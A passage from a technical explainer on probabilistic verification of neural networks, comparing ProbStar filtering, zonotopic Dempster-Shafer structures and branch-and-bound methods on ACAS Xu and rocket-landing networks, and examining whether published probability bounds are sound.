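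The soundness of the bounds depends less on the choice of integration routine than on what the routine returns. A sound verifier needs two numbers that are certain to enclose the probability. Widely used software for these integrals, such as the R package mvtnorm, which offers Genz's original code, returns an estimate and, at best, an estimate of its error. MathWorks describes the second output of its MATLAB function as an error estimate. The Python library statsmodels lets the user set an absolute tolerance, a relative tolerance and a maximum number of function evaluations, and advises raising the maximum if the reported error is too large. Such a routine can therefore stop before it reaches the tolerance.

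### The objection

Goubault and Putot raised this problem in 2024, calling ProbStar a hybrid method that propagates sets with a guarantee but estimates their probabilities "in a non guaranteed manner".

They also repeated the exact analysis of network 1-6 under P2 on their own computer. Together with the values that the ProbStar team published, there are now five results for the same quantity:

| Exact analysis of network 1-6, P2 | Violation probability |
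|---|---|
| Published in 2023 | 0.0000187 |
| Repeated by Goubault and Putot, 8 cores | 0.0000156 |
| Repeated by Goubault and Putot, 4 cores | 0.0000068 |
| Repeated by Goubault and Putot, 1 core | 0.0000072 |
| Published in 2025 | 0.0000091 |

The number of processor cores should not affect an exact answer. It changes the order in which the computer adds the terms, but that affects only the last few of about 16 digits. The most natural reading of the table is that the estimator is randomised, so its results vary from run to run, although the table does not rule out a fault in how the program divides the work.

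The results differ by a factor of almost three, which is surprising even for random estimates. The total is a sum over roughly 80,000 unsafe sets. If the sets contributed about equally and each estimate had an independent error of 100 per cent, the errors would mostly cancel and leave the total off by about 0.4 per cent. The much larger variation suggests that a few sets dominate the sum, that some estimates have errors far above 100 per cent, or that the errors are not independent.

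The differences could change a verdict. If a requirement allowed one violation in 100,000 draws, the first two results in the table would refute it and the other three would prove it.

In the 2025 StarV paper, Tran and colleagues credit Goubault and Putot's work with handling more general input uncertainties and providing guaranteed results. They write that their own tool "precisely estimates" the violation probability. They do not respond to the objection.

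### Do the totals add up?

Readers can check the published results by adding the probabilities of the surviving and discarded sets. At any threshold, the sum must equal the input probability, which the formula for a box gives directly.

Most published results do not list the total probability of the surviving sets. Network 1-7 under P3 and network 1-9 under P4 are exceptions. Every allowed input violates the property in these two cases, so the lower bound L is the total probability of the surviving sets, and the upper bound L + D should equal the input probability.

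| Case | Year | p_f | Survivors plus discarded | Input probability | Missing | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-7, P3 | 2023 | 0 | 0.976871 | 0.986574 | 0.0097 | 0 |
| 1-7, P3 | 2023 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.9804 | 0.986574 | 0.0062 | 0.0003 |
| 1-9, P4 | 2023 | 0 | 0.989244 | 0.989244 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-9, P4 | 2023 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.98 | 0.989244 | 0.0092 | 0.0004 |
| 1-7, P3 | 2025 | 0 | 0.986574 | 0.986574 | 0 | 0 |
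| 1-7, P3 | 2025 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.985307 | 0.986574 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| 1-9, P4 | 2025 | 0 | 0.989244 | 0.989244 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-9, P4 | 2025 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.989244 | 0.989244 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the eight totals fall short. In the 2025 case the missing probability is nearly four times the reported gap, and in the two filtered cases from 2023 it is more than 20 times the gap. All three of these intervals lie entirely below the value they should contain. The filtered interval for P3 in 2023 also misses the "exact" value from the same year, 0.976871, which is below the interval's lower bound of 0.9801.

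The comparison assumes that the 2023 and 2025 experiments used the same input distribution. Goubault and Putot's description of the 2023 inputs matches the 2025 set-up. The exact result for P4 in 2023 agrees with this to six digits.

Rounding in the final addition cannot explain the missing probability. In double precision, adding 500 numbers with a total near 1 causes an error below 10⁻¹³. Either the estimates for some sets are too low, or the program lost some sets without recording them, and the published figures do not show which.

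If the program underestimates the survivors' probability, L becomes too low but remains a valid lower bound. The upper bound, L + D, can fall below the true violation probability, as it did here. A verifier could then "prove" a requirement that the network does not meet.

With a limit of 0.1, an error of this size would not change the verdict for most of the P2 results in the 2023 experiments. The exception is network 2-2, whose filtered upper bound of 0.0940 leaves a margin of 0.0060, slightly less than the 0.0062 missing from the filtered P3 result. Nothing in the tables shows that the P2 run lost as much, and the reported exact value of 0.0354 is far below the limit, but the filtered bounds alone no longer prove that the true value is below it.

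### Four hits in ten million

StarV's results also include a Monte Carlo check, which runs the network on random inputs and counts the violations. For network 1-6 under P2, ten million inputs gave an estimate of 0.0000004, which corresponds to four violations.

The exact analysis in the same table gives a probability of 0.0000091, which implies about 91 violations. If that were the true probability, the chance of seeing four or fewer would be below one in 10³⁰. The 2023 value implies 187 violations. Even the filtered lower bound, 0.0000039, implies 39, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would then be roughly one in a trillion. The four observed violations are consistent with a probability between about one in ten million and one in a million (95 per cent confidence interval).

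If the sampling is right, the exact value is about 20 times too high and the filtered lower bound is invalid. Under P3 and P4, the totals are too low instead, so a single constant bias cannot explain both errors.

But the sampling could also be at fault. Tran and colleagues do not specify the sampler's distribution, and a different one could explain the disagreement. The sampling estimates for P3 and P4 are both 1, which suggests that the sampler drew only from the allowed box. It could also have drawn from the whole Gaussian, if the inputs outside the box also violated those properties. This uncertainty doesn't make the exact value more plausible, because violations outside the box could only add to the 91 expected inside it.

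Other verifiers' bounds are too wide to settle the question. Goubault and Putot's own method places the violation probability between 0 and 0.020. The bounds on safety in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* imply a range of 0 to 0.0153. Repeating the sampling would be more informative and fairly quick, since the original took less than four minutes. If the sampler saved every violating input, anyone could check which of the 80,621 unsafe polytopes contain them and compare the counts with the estimated probabilities.

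The hull-generation paper also lists results for ProbStar, but these are not an independent check. After allowing for the probability outside the box, all nine upper bounds on the violation probability and eight of the nine lower bounds match the 2023 figures to the precision printed. The exception is network 1-6, for which the paper gives 0.997192 as ProbStar's upper bound on the probability of safety. That would mean a violation probability of at least 0.0028, about 150 times the 2023 exact value. The 2023 lower bound corresponds to a safety probability of 0.999997, so someone most likely dropped three nines from 0.999997192.

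### How small errors add up

Even a good integration routine is risky with this many sets. MathWorks gives an example of a two-dimensional integral with an estimated error of 10⁻⁸. If each of the 80,621 integrals over unsafe sets for network 1-6 had an error of that size, and all the errors had the same sign, the total would be off by 0.0008, almost 90 times the violation probability that StarV reports. If the signs were random and independent, the typical total error would be about 0.0000028, nearly a third of the reported value.

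An absolute tolerance is a poor choice for such small sets. The average unsafe part has a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a routine could return zero for it and still meet a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. A relative tolerance works better because all the terms are positive: if every estimate is within 1 per cent of its true value, so is the total. However, reaching a given relative accuracy takes much more computation on an improbable set. Plain sampling would need about nine billion draws to expect one hit in the average unsafe part, so a verifier needs something like Genz's or Botev's method.

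The discarded mass, D, has the same weakness. For network 1-6, D is 0.0538, the sum of at least 5,383 small probabilities. If these estimates were 2 per cent too low on average, the upper bound would be too low by about 0.001.

The comparison with the threshold is less sensitive to integration error. Suppose a set has a true probability of 0.00002, but the routine returns 0.000009 and the filter discards the set at p_f = 10⁻⁵. The bounds hold whichever sets the verifier drops, so discarding this one does no harm, but adding 0.000009 to D instead of 0.00002 does.

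Errors can also enter before the integration. StarV sends its linear programs to the solvers Gurobi or GLPK, which use floating-point arithmetic and normally accept solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount. A solver could therefore misjudge whether a neuron can change sign, or whether a very thin set is empty. Yang and colleagues blamed rounding for the disagreement over how many ACAS Xu networks are unsafe. So the set computation is not strictly guaranteed either, unless the tool controls these errors.

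### What would make the bounds certain again?

One improvement that needs little computation is to calculate the upper bound as I − S, where I is the input probability, known almost exactly, and S is the total probability of the inputs that the verifier has proved safe. With exact arithmetic this equals L + D, but if the program loses a set of inputs, L + D omits its probability, whereas I − S counts it as possibly unsafe.

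For P3 and P4 no input is safe, so S is zero and the upper bound is the input probability. The filtered interval for P3 in 2025 becomes 0.984972 to 0.986574, which contains the correct value at its upper end. The two intervals from 2023 also become valid. (Rescaling all the estimates until they add up to I would hide the discrepancy, but it would not make any individual estimate correct.)

Another advantage of subtraction is that the verifier no longer needs an upper bound on any set's probability. It needs only lower bounds on the unsafe parts, which add up to L, and lower bounds on the safe parts, which add up to S. Those lower bounds must still be certain, so subtraction would not repair the P2 result if the estimates there are too high, as the Monte Carlo sample suggests.

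A verifier can get a guaranteed lower bound by packing boxes into the polytope and adding their probabilities. In the half-square, cutting both coordinates at zero gives four boxes. One lies inside the region, one lies outside apart from a corner, and the diagonal crosses the other two. The probability is therefore between 0.1165 and 0.3496. Cutting each of the two crossed boxes into four, at the half units, narrows this to between 0.174 and 0.292. With further cuts, both bounds approach the true value of 0.2330. But the computation grows quickly with the number of coefficients. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the number that the boundary crosses in two dimensions, but multiplies it by about 16 in five. The verifier would also have to repeat the process for thousands of sets.

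*A Dynamic Programming Approach to Evaluating Multivariate Gaussian Probabilities* (2018) turns the integral over a polytope into a problem of choosing the best action at each step, and solves an approximate version of it. The approximation error can be bounded before the calculation starts, so a user can ask for any accuracy, but the paper acknowledges that the method requires substantial computation. *Holonomic gradient method for the probability content of a simplex region* (2015) also avoids random sampling, so its results would not vary with a random seed. It starts from integration limits for which the answer is known, moves them gradually to the required position, and uses differential equations to track how the integral changes. Solving these equations numerically introduces an error that a sound verifier would have to bound.

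Outward rounding deals with the remaining floating-point error by rounding every operation on a lower bound down and every operation on an upper bound up, so the true value stays between the bounds. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that a practical verifier must allow for floating-point errors. Their own algorithm does not, but they say it could be extended to do so. Researchers who verify Markov decision processes, which combine random transitions with choices, have gone further. The artifact for *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) accompanies a program whose floating-point calculation has a formal proof of correctness. However, outward rounding does not remove the sampling error in a random estimate.

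A tool could also keep its random estimator and report its bounds with a stated confidence. The filtered analysis of network 1-6 involves at least 12,919 integrals. To have 99 per cent confidence that all of them lie within their error margins, each could have a failure probability of only about 8 × 10⁻⁷. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, this requires a margin of about five standard errors per integral, instead of the usual 2.6 for a single 99 per cent interval. The bounds would still be only probably sound, and the Gaussian assumption is least reliable for thin polytopes, where a few draws can dominate an estimate.

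The remaining option is to avoid general polytopes. A verifier that divides the inputs into boxes, as branch and bound does, can calculate the probability of each box from the error function. This also works for correlated Gaussian inputs, because the verifier can write them as a linear transformation of independent ones and treat that transformation as an extra first layer of the network. The closed form can lose precision far from the mean. For an interval from 8.5 to 9 standard deviations above the mean, both values of the error function round to 1 in double precision, so their difference is zero, although the true probability is about 10⁻¹⁷. Within StarV's limits of three standard deviations, this loss of precision is negligible unless a box is extremely narrow.

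## Is it better to enlarge sets than to discard them?

To save work, filtering discards improbable sets while keeping the rest exact. Over-approximation instead enlarges sets into simpler shapes. This keeps all the probability in the calculation, but the verifier can no longer determine exactly which outputs that probability leads to.

The two methods lose precision for different reasons. Filtering gives a probability interval whose width is the total probability of the discarded sets. When sets are enlarged instead, the width is the total probability of those that lie partly inside the forbidden region, including any that do so only because the verifier enlarged them.

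### Enclosing all the inputs at once

Early methods analysed the whole range of likely inputs at once. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses existing tools to find two linear functions of the input that serve as lower and upper bounds on the network's margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. A linear function of Gaussian inputs is Gaussian, so the error function gives the probability that each bound is positive. The probability of a positive margin lies between these two probabilities. In tests with independent, bounded noise on each pixel, accepting a failure probability of 0.01 per cent allowed the method to certify 76 per cent more noise than a worst-case analysis on a two-layer digit-recognition network, but only 11 per cent more on a seven-layer network for small photographs.

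Fazlyab and colleagues start from an ellipsoid that contains the random input with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. They enclose the network's outputs for that region in another ellipsoid, found by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. If the output ellipsoid avoids the forbidden region, the violation probability is at most 5 per cent, but the method gives no lower bound. It works even if the user knows only the mean and covariance of the inputs, though the input ellipsoid must then be larger. With two inputs, it is 2.6 times as wide in every direction as the ellipsoid for a Gaussian. Their experiment used networks with two inputs and at most 50 hidden neurons.

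### Intervals with weights

Goubault and Putot divide the range of each input into intervals and weight each interval by the probability that the input falls in it. The weighted intervals for an input form an interval Dempster-Shafer structure (DSI).

The one-input network from the earlier example fails when x is at least 1.5. If the range from −3 to 3 is split at the whole numbers, interval arithmetic bounds the output on each interval by adding the terms' smallest possible values for the lower bound and their largest for the upper bound. For x between 2 and 3, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 1 and 2, ReLU(x − 2) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(−x − 2) is 0, so y lies between 1 and 3.

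| Inputs x | Weight | Range of y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 0.0214 | −1 to 0 | safe |
| −2 to 1 (three intervals) | 0.8186 | 0 | safe |
| 1 to 2 | 0.1359 | 0 to 1 | undecided |
| 2 to 3 | 0.0214 | 1 to 3 | unsafe |

Outputs of 0.5 or more are forbidden, so the probability of an unsafe output is at least 0.0214 and at most 0.0214 + 0.1359 = 0.1573. The exact probability is 0.0655. As with any Dempster-Shafer structure, the verifier has to allow for all or none of the 0.1359 being unsafe. Extra cuts at 1.4 and 1.6 would leave only 0.0260 undecided.

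A DSI can also represent an input whose distribution is only partly known. The cumulative distribution function of an input X gives, for each x, the probability that X is at most x. A probability box, or p-box, is a lower and an upper such function, and represents every distribution whose function lies between them.

Suppose X is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean anywhere from 0 to 1. To represent this by four intervals of weight 0.25, the verifier finds the lowest point where each quarter of the distribution could start and the highest point where it could end. The second quarter starts at −0.67 if the mean is 0 and ends at 1 if the mean is 1, so its interval runs from −0.67 to 1. Neighbouring intervals overlap because the boundaries between quarters depend on the mean, which is uncertain.

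### From intervals to zonotopes

With several inputs, interval arithmetic does not preserve the relationships between neurons. Goubault and Putot illustrate this with a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are uniform on the ranges −2 to 2 and −1 to 1. Its hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and one output is their sum. That output is at least 2 exactly when x₁ is at least 1, so the exact probability is 0.25.

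A verifier that stores a separate DSI for each neuron forgets that both hidden neurons depend on x₁. It has to allow for combinations of values that never occur together, and finer intervals don't fix this:

| Intervals per input | Bounds with DSIs | Bounds with DSZ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0.25 to 0.251 |

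The last column comes from their main method, which uses zonotopic Dempster-Shafer structures (DSZ). A zonotope is the set of points

c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₘgₘ, where each εᵢ lies between −1 and 1.

A zonotope is a star set with a very simple predicate. Several neurons can share the same εᵢ, which preserves the relation between them, and affine maps of zonotopes can be computed exactly.

The sets grow at ReLU neurons. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, exact analysis would split the set. DSZ instead lets the output take any value between λz and λz − λl, where λ = u/(u − l). If z ranges from −1 to 3, λ is 0.75, so the output lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. This band always contains the true ReLU output, but it also includes impossible values. When z is 0, for instance, the true output is 0 and the band extends to 0.75. Each such neuron adds one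 new coefficient ε to the zonotope, and the number of zonotopes stays the same.

The whole method has four steps:

1. Cut each input's range into weighted intervals.
2. Form every combination of one interval per input. Each combination is a cell, and for independent inputs its weight is the product of the intervals' weights.
3. Pass each cell through the network as a zonotope.
4. Add up the weights wₖ of the output zonotopes Zₖ.

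The bounds are

Σ wₖ over all Zₖ inside U ≤ p ≤ Σ wₖ over all Zₖ that touch U.

In the two-input example with 1,000 intervals per input, the remaining gap of 0.001 is the weight of the single column of cells next to the line x₁ = 1. Every weight is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, so DSZ doesn't need to integrate over a polytope, the step of ProbStar analysis that Goubault and Putot object to.

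### DSZ and filtering on the same networks

Goubault and Putot tested DSZ on the aircraft and rocket networks and compared it with the 2023 ProbStar results. The widths below are calculated from their figures. All filtering used p_f = 10⁻⁵.

| Case | DSZ bounds | DSZ width | Filtered width | DSZ time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ACAS Xu P2** | | | | |
| 1-6 | 0 to 0.0200 | 0.020 | 0.053 | 46 |
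| 2-2 | 0.0042 to 0.0809 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 48 |
| 2-9 | 0 to 0.0775 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 51 |
| 3-1 | 0.0165 to 0.0879 | 0.071 | 0.042 | 44 |
| 3-6 | 0.0167 to 0.1111 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 52 |
| 3-7 | 0.00006 to 0.1361 | 0.136 | 0.073 | 44 |
| 4-1 | 0.00001 to 0.0535 | 0.054 | 0.071 | 41 |
| 4-7 | 0.0129 to 0.1056 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 44 |
| 5-3 | 0 to 0.0394 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 40 |
| **ACAS Xu P3 and P4** | | | | |
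| 1-7 (P3) | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.25 |
| 1-9 (P4) | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| **Rocket landing** | | | | |
| Property 1, network 0 | 0 to 0.0339 | 0.034 | 0.067 | 78 |
| Property 2, network 0 | 0 to 0.0135 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 84 |
| Property 1, network 1 | 0 to 0.0199 | 0.020 | 0.054 | 81 |
| Property 2, network 1 | 0 to 0.00055 | 0.00055 | 0.016 | 69 |

Neither method always gives the narrower interval. Under P2, filtering gives the narrower one for six networks and DSZ for three. On the rocket networks, DSZ gives the narrower interval in all four cases, by factors of 2 to 29. These networks almost never violate their properties, so few cells should lie near the forbidden region. The filter still adds the probability of every improbable set to the upper bound, even when the set is obviously safe.

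Filtering gives a higher lower bound than DSZ for all nine networks under P2. It keeps the exact shape of each surviving ProbStar, so the verifier can measure the unsafe part, whereas DSZ counts a cell only if the whole enlarged output set is forbidden. Filtering showed that networks 1-6, 2-9 and 5-3 can violate the property, but DSZ could not show this because it found no such cell for them.

DSZ gives the better upper bound on five of the nine networks. Running both methods and keeping the better lower and upper bounds can therefore give a narrower interval than either method alone. For network 2-2, this gives 0.0195 to 0.0809, if both bounds are valid. With a limit of one in ten, each method proves that six of the nine networks meet the requirement. Together they prove it for seven, because only DSZ succeeds on 2-9 and only filtering succeeds on 3-7.

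The bounds of exactly 1 under P3 and P4 assume that every input lies in the allowed box. Goubault and Putot trim the outermost intervals to the box without reducing their weights, so the weights still add up to 1. StarV's probabilities add up to the input probability. Rescaling the filtered bounds to match widens them by just over 1 per cent, but the same method still gives the narrower bounds in every row.

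### Is DSZ really faster?

In the published timings, filtering took 3.5 to 10 times as long as DSZ under P2, and 6 to 27 times as long on the rocket networks. But the two methods were timed on different computers, and only the ProbStar runs could use several cores. When Goubault and Putot repeated the filtered analysis of network 1-6 on their own laptop, it took 425 seconds on eight cores and 1,489 seconds on one. DSZ took 46 seconds on the same laptop, about 32 times as fast as the single-core filtered run.

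The DSZ times under P2 vary little between networks because they depend mainly on the number of cells, which the user fixes in advance. Goubault and Putot cut the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 600,000 cells. They chose these numbers by hand, guided by the widths of the input ranges, and used them for every P2 network. The reported time doesn't include the work of choosing them.

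They also tried a simple automatic procedure on network 1-6. It starts with a single cell and makes further cuts according to a sensitivity analysis until the interval is narrower than 0.05. This took 112 seconds and gave bounds of 0 and 0.0276. The automatic version was slower and less precise than the hand-chosen one, but its interval was about half as wide as the one from filtering.

The table compares only one setting of each method. A lower threshold would narrow the filtered intervals, and more cells would narrow the DSZ intervals, but either change would take more time. With five inputs, halving every interval multiplies the number of cells by 32. The rocket networks needed about 1.8 million cells even though several of their inputs were not cut. Dividing each of their nine inputs into ten intervals would make a billion cells, and cutting each of the 784 pixels of a small image once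 would make 2⁷⁸⁴. Filtering is also difficult with many inputs, but it splits a set only where the network changes from one linear piece to another.

### Uncertain distributions and dependent inputs

DSZ accepts p-boxes as inputs, which a ProbStar with a single Gaussian can't represent. Suppose the input of the one-input network has standard deviation 1 and a mean between 0 and 0.5. Ignoring the limits at ±3, the probability that x is at least 1.5 is 0.067 for the lowest mean and 0.159 for the highest. A verifier with a p-box would return an interval that contains both numbers. More computation could not make the interval narrower than 0.067 to 0.159, because both values are possible given what the user knows. Running a ProbStar analysis for several means would give a separate answer for each, but would not cover the means in between.

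However, DSZ requires independent inputs, since it multiplies the weights of their intervals. Copulas can remove this restriction. A copula is a function C that combines the cumulative distributions of individual inputs into their joint distribution. For two inputs,

P(X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)).

The weight of a cell then follows from the values of C at its corners. If the cell covers the cumulative probabilities from a₁ to b₁ and from a₂ to b₂, its weight is

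C(b₁, b₂) − C(a₁, b₂) − C(b₁, a₂) + C(a₁, a₂).

For independent inputs, C(u, v) = uv and the formula reduces to a product. For inputs that always rise and fall together, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v. These two copulas produce the 44-fold difference in the earlier example of two Gaussian inputs.

*Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, a January 2026 seminar by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, combines DSIs with a known copula and updates the copula at every layer. In the two-input example, with 1,000 intervals per input, this narrows the bounds from [0.062, 0.502] with plain DSIs to [0.248, 0.252]. But with Gaussian inputs and only ten intervals each, it raises the upper bound from 0.27 to 0.98. At each ReLU layer, the method merges all the intervals that contain zero or negative values, which can discard a lot of information.

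The copula method also works with smooth activation functions, and Goubault and colleagues applied it to sigmoid networks that imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. They acknowledge that it takes more computation than zonotopes and that its intervals still grow too wide in deep networks.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues go further by allowing the copula to be uncertain. They give each interval a lower and an upper weight, and they bound the dependence between inputs with a lower and an upper function, allowing every copula in between. The resulting bounds hold for every distribution that fits this description. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the number of intervals grows exponentially from layer to layer. They have not yet implemented the method, so it has no ACAS Xu results to compare with filtering.

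Sampling can help show how much of the width of a DSZ interval comes from enlarged sets and how much from real uncertainty about the inputs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) draw samples that cover a p-box and run the network on them. They prove error bounds on the result when the covering is dense enough. They test the method on ACAS Xu, both as a standalone verifier and as a partial check on how conservative the set-based approach is.

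### Enlarging the sets that the filter discards

A verifier could combine the two methods by following the probable sets exactly and passing each improbable set through the remaining layers with an over-approximation that takes little compute, instead of leaving it unclassified. The following argument is derived from the filter's proof and does not describe a feature of StarV.

The over-approximation sorts the discarded mass D into three parts: D_safe for sets whose enlarged outputs avoid the forbidden region, D_unsafe for sets whose enlarged outputs lie wholly inside it, and D_und for the rest. The bounds become

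L + D_unsafe ≤ p ≤ L + D_unsafe + D_und.

The new bounds are at least as tight as the original bounds, L and L + D, because D_unsafe and D_und add up to at most D.

In the one-input example with p_f = 0.05, the filter discards the intervals from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3, each with probability 0.0214. The original bounds are 0.0441 and 0.0869. Interval arithmetic shows that the first interval is safe, because y is at most 0 there, and that the second is unsafe, because y is at least 1 there. Both bounds become 0.0441 + 0.0214 = 0.0655, the exact answer, and the verifier does not have to split either interval further.

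With p_f = 0.2, the result depends on when the verifier filters. If it checks only at the end of the layer, it discards the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 separately. It can show that the second is unsafe, so the bounds are 0.0214 and 0.1573. If it checks after every neuron, it discards the whole interval from 1 to 3 before cutting it at 2. Interval arithmetic then gives outputs between 0 and 3, which is not enough to show whether the interval is safe or unsafe, so the lower bound stays at 0. The timing does not affect the bounds in plain filtering, but here it is better to discard sets later, when they are smaller and easier to classify.

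The extra step might not take long. For network 1-6 under P2, the filtered interval from 2023 implies that at least 5,283 sets were discarded. The number can't exceed 376,352, the total number of output sets in StarV's exact analysis. DSZ processed about 13,000 cells per second on this network. At that rate, the discarded sets would take between 0.4 and 29 seconds, compared with 207 seconds for the filtered analysis. Enclosing each discarded polytope in a zonotope would take additional time. It is harder to predict how much the gap would shrink, because an improbable set can still be large if it lies far from the mean, and the over-approximation may then be too loose to classify it.

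*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) presents the closest published method, ApproxLine, which was developed for networks that generate images. Its input is a line segment between two points that each encode an image. As the network bends the line, the tool splits it into straight segments and records the probability of each. It replaces short neighbouring segments with a box that carries their combined probability, and passes the box through the remaining layers by interval arithmetic. At the output, the probability of a box wholly inside the region of interest counts towards both the lower and upper bounds, and that of a box that only partly overlaps the region counts towards the upper bound alone.

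Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on an image generator and a classifier with almost 100,000 neurons between them. For 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, they bounded how often the classifier recognised the correct attributes in images along the line between the two faces. The intervals averaged less than 0.002 wide and took less than 30 seconds to compute, whereas exact analysis often ran out of memory. In another test, which gradually added a moustache to a face, they found that the probability of the classifier's "no beard" output staying correct was between 0.83522 and 0.83528. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues later presented a version called GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021).

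These results support enlarging small pieces instead of discarding them, but in an easier setting. ApproxLine's inputs vary along a single line and are uniformly distributed in the experiments, so a segment's probability can be computed from its length on the original line, without integrating over a polytope. ApproxLine also selects the segments to enlarge based on their length inside the network, not their probability. Nobody seems to have tested enlarging pieces with ProbStars, where they have five or nine dimensions.

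## Is it better to split the input until little is undecided?

Filtering and over-approximation both push sets forward through the network. A verifier can instead split the input box into smaller boxes, try to prove each one wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and keep splitting those it can't decide. This strategy is called branch and bound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) applies it to violation probabilities with an algorithm called PV.

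### Cutting boxes

PV starts with a single box that holds every input, a lower bound ℓ₀ = 0 and an upper bound u₀ = 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take the most probable undecided boxes, as many as the computer can process at once.
2. Calculate limits on the network's output over each of them.
3. Remove the boxes that these limits prove wholly unsafe or wholly safe, and update the bounds.
4. Cut each remaining box in two and put the halves back on the list.

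The updates in round t are

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + P(boxes proved unsafe in round t)

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − P(boxes proved safe in round t).

An undecided box counts towards the upper bound but not the lower one, so the gap uₜ − ℓₜ is always the total probability of the undecided boxes.

For step 2, PV normally uses CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation. Where a neuron can be active or inactive, CROWN encloses its ReLU between two straight lines. It then combines the lines of all the neurons into two linear functions of the input, one above the output and one below it. In the absolute-value network with inputs from −3 to 3, the upper lines for the two neurons are 0.5x + 1.5 and −0.5x + 1.5. Their sum is 3, the true maximum. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately by 3, so its upper bound on the output is 6.

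Suppose again that outputs of 2 or more are forbidden and x follows a standard Gaussian. The verifier cuts every undecided box at its midpoint and starts the upper bound at the input probability, as StarV's convention requires. The bounds then change as follows.

| Cuts at | Newly decided inputs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.9973 |
| ±1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 are safe | 0 | 0.1309 |
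| ±2.25 | beyond ±2.25 are unsafe | 0.0217 | 0.1309 |
| ±1.875 | between 1.5 and 1.875, on both sides, are safe | 0.0217 | 0.0581 |
| ±2.0625 | between 2.0625 and 2.25, on both sides, are unsafe | 0.0365 | 0.0581 |

The exact value is 0.0428. The boundaries between safe and unsafe inputs are at x = 2 and x = −2, and repeated halving never cuts exactly there. Two boxes therefore always remain undecided, although further halving makes them as small as the user likes.

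With several inputs, PV also has to choose which one to cut. It can cut the longest side of the box, or it can use quick interval arithmetic to estimate the improvement from cutting each input and choose the largest. On a set of 18 fairness problems, Boetius and colleagues solved eight by cutting the longest side and all 18 by estimating the improvement first. Replacing CROWN with interval arithmetic reduced the number solved from 18 to 14.

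PV does not need limits on the inputs. It cuts an unbounded input at zero and then at points twice as far out each time, until the outermost boxes have hardly any probability. PV therefore does not have to add the probability outside the box to its maximum, as StarV does to cover the whole Gaussian.

### When PV is sound and complete

PV's bounds are sound if the limits on the output are valid, because PV then never puts a box in the wrong total. Completeness takes more. Boetius and colleagues prove it under these conditions:

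- The requirement does not hold with exact equality. If the violation probability were exactly 0.1 and the limit were 0.1, the bounds would close in on 0.1 from both sides and might never settle the question.
- Outputs exactly on the border of the forbidden region have probability zero.
- The limits on the output tighten to a single value as a box shrinks to a point, which is true of both CROWN and interval arithmetic.
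- PV eventually cuts every input and eventually returns to every box of positive probability.

The quick-trial rule does not satisfy the last condition, because it could keep ignoring some input. Boetius and colleagues used it in their main experiments anyway because it was the fastest. A mixed rule that periodically cuts the longest side satisfies the condition and also solved all 18 fairness problems, but took slightly longer.

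The probability of a box has a closed form for many distributions, including most of the common one-dimensional distributions, mixtures of them, and Bayesian networks, which describe dependent variables through a chain of conditional probabilities. PV therefore avoids the error from integrating over polytopes, though its bounds don't account for floating-point rounding.

### The same gap with a different stopping rule

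In both filtering and PV, the gap is the probability of the inputs the verifier has not classified. These inputs are in the discarded sets for filtering and in the boxes still on the list for PV.

With a filter, the user sets the threshold before the run and, if the resulting gap is too large, has to lower the threshold and run the analysis again. PV needs no threshold and has valid bounds after every round, so it can stop once the gap is small enough, the requirement is decided or time runs out. A filtering verifier can track the discarded mass during the run, but it has no useful lower bound until the surviving sets reach the output.

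PV could also stop once every undecided box has a probability below some cut-off, as the filter does. Like the filter, it would then no longer control the size of the gap, because many small probabilities can add up to a large total.

The two methods leave different inputs unclassified. The filter drops sets because the network has cut them into small pieces, even if all their outputs are obviously safe. PV can classify a box that spans thousands of linear pieces if CROWN's bounds don't cross the border between safe and unsafe outputs. In the earlier example of a million equally probable pieces, the filter discards everything, but PV might prove the whole input box safe in one step if the outputs are far from the forbidden region. But PV never classifies a box that contains both safe and unsafe inputs, while ProbStar analysis can directly measure the unsafe part of a set that survives the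 filter.

### How PV performed

The 18 fairness problems come from FairSquare, an older verifier that also divides the inputs into boxes. It finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. Three networks with one or two hidden neurons each predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from age, education and, in one case, capital gains. The task is to show that the rate of positive predictions for women is at least 0.85 times the rate for men. Each network is tested with two versions of this rule and three input distributions, which gives 18 problems.

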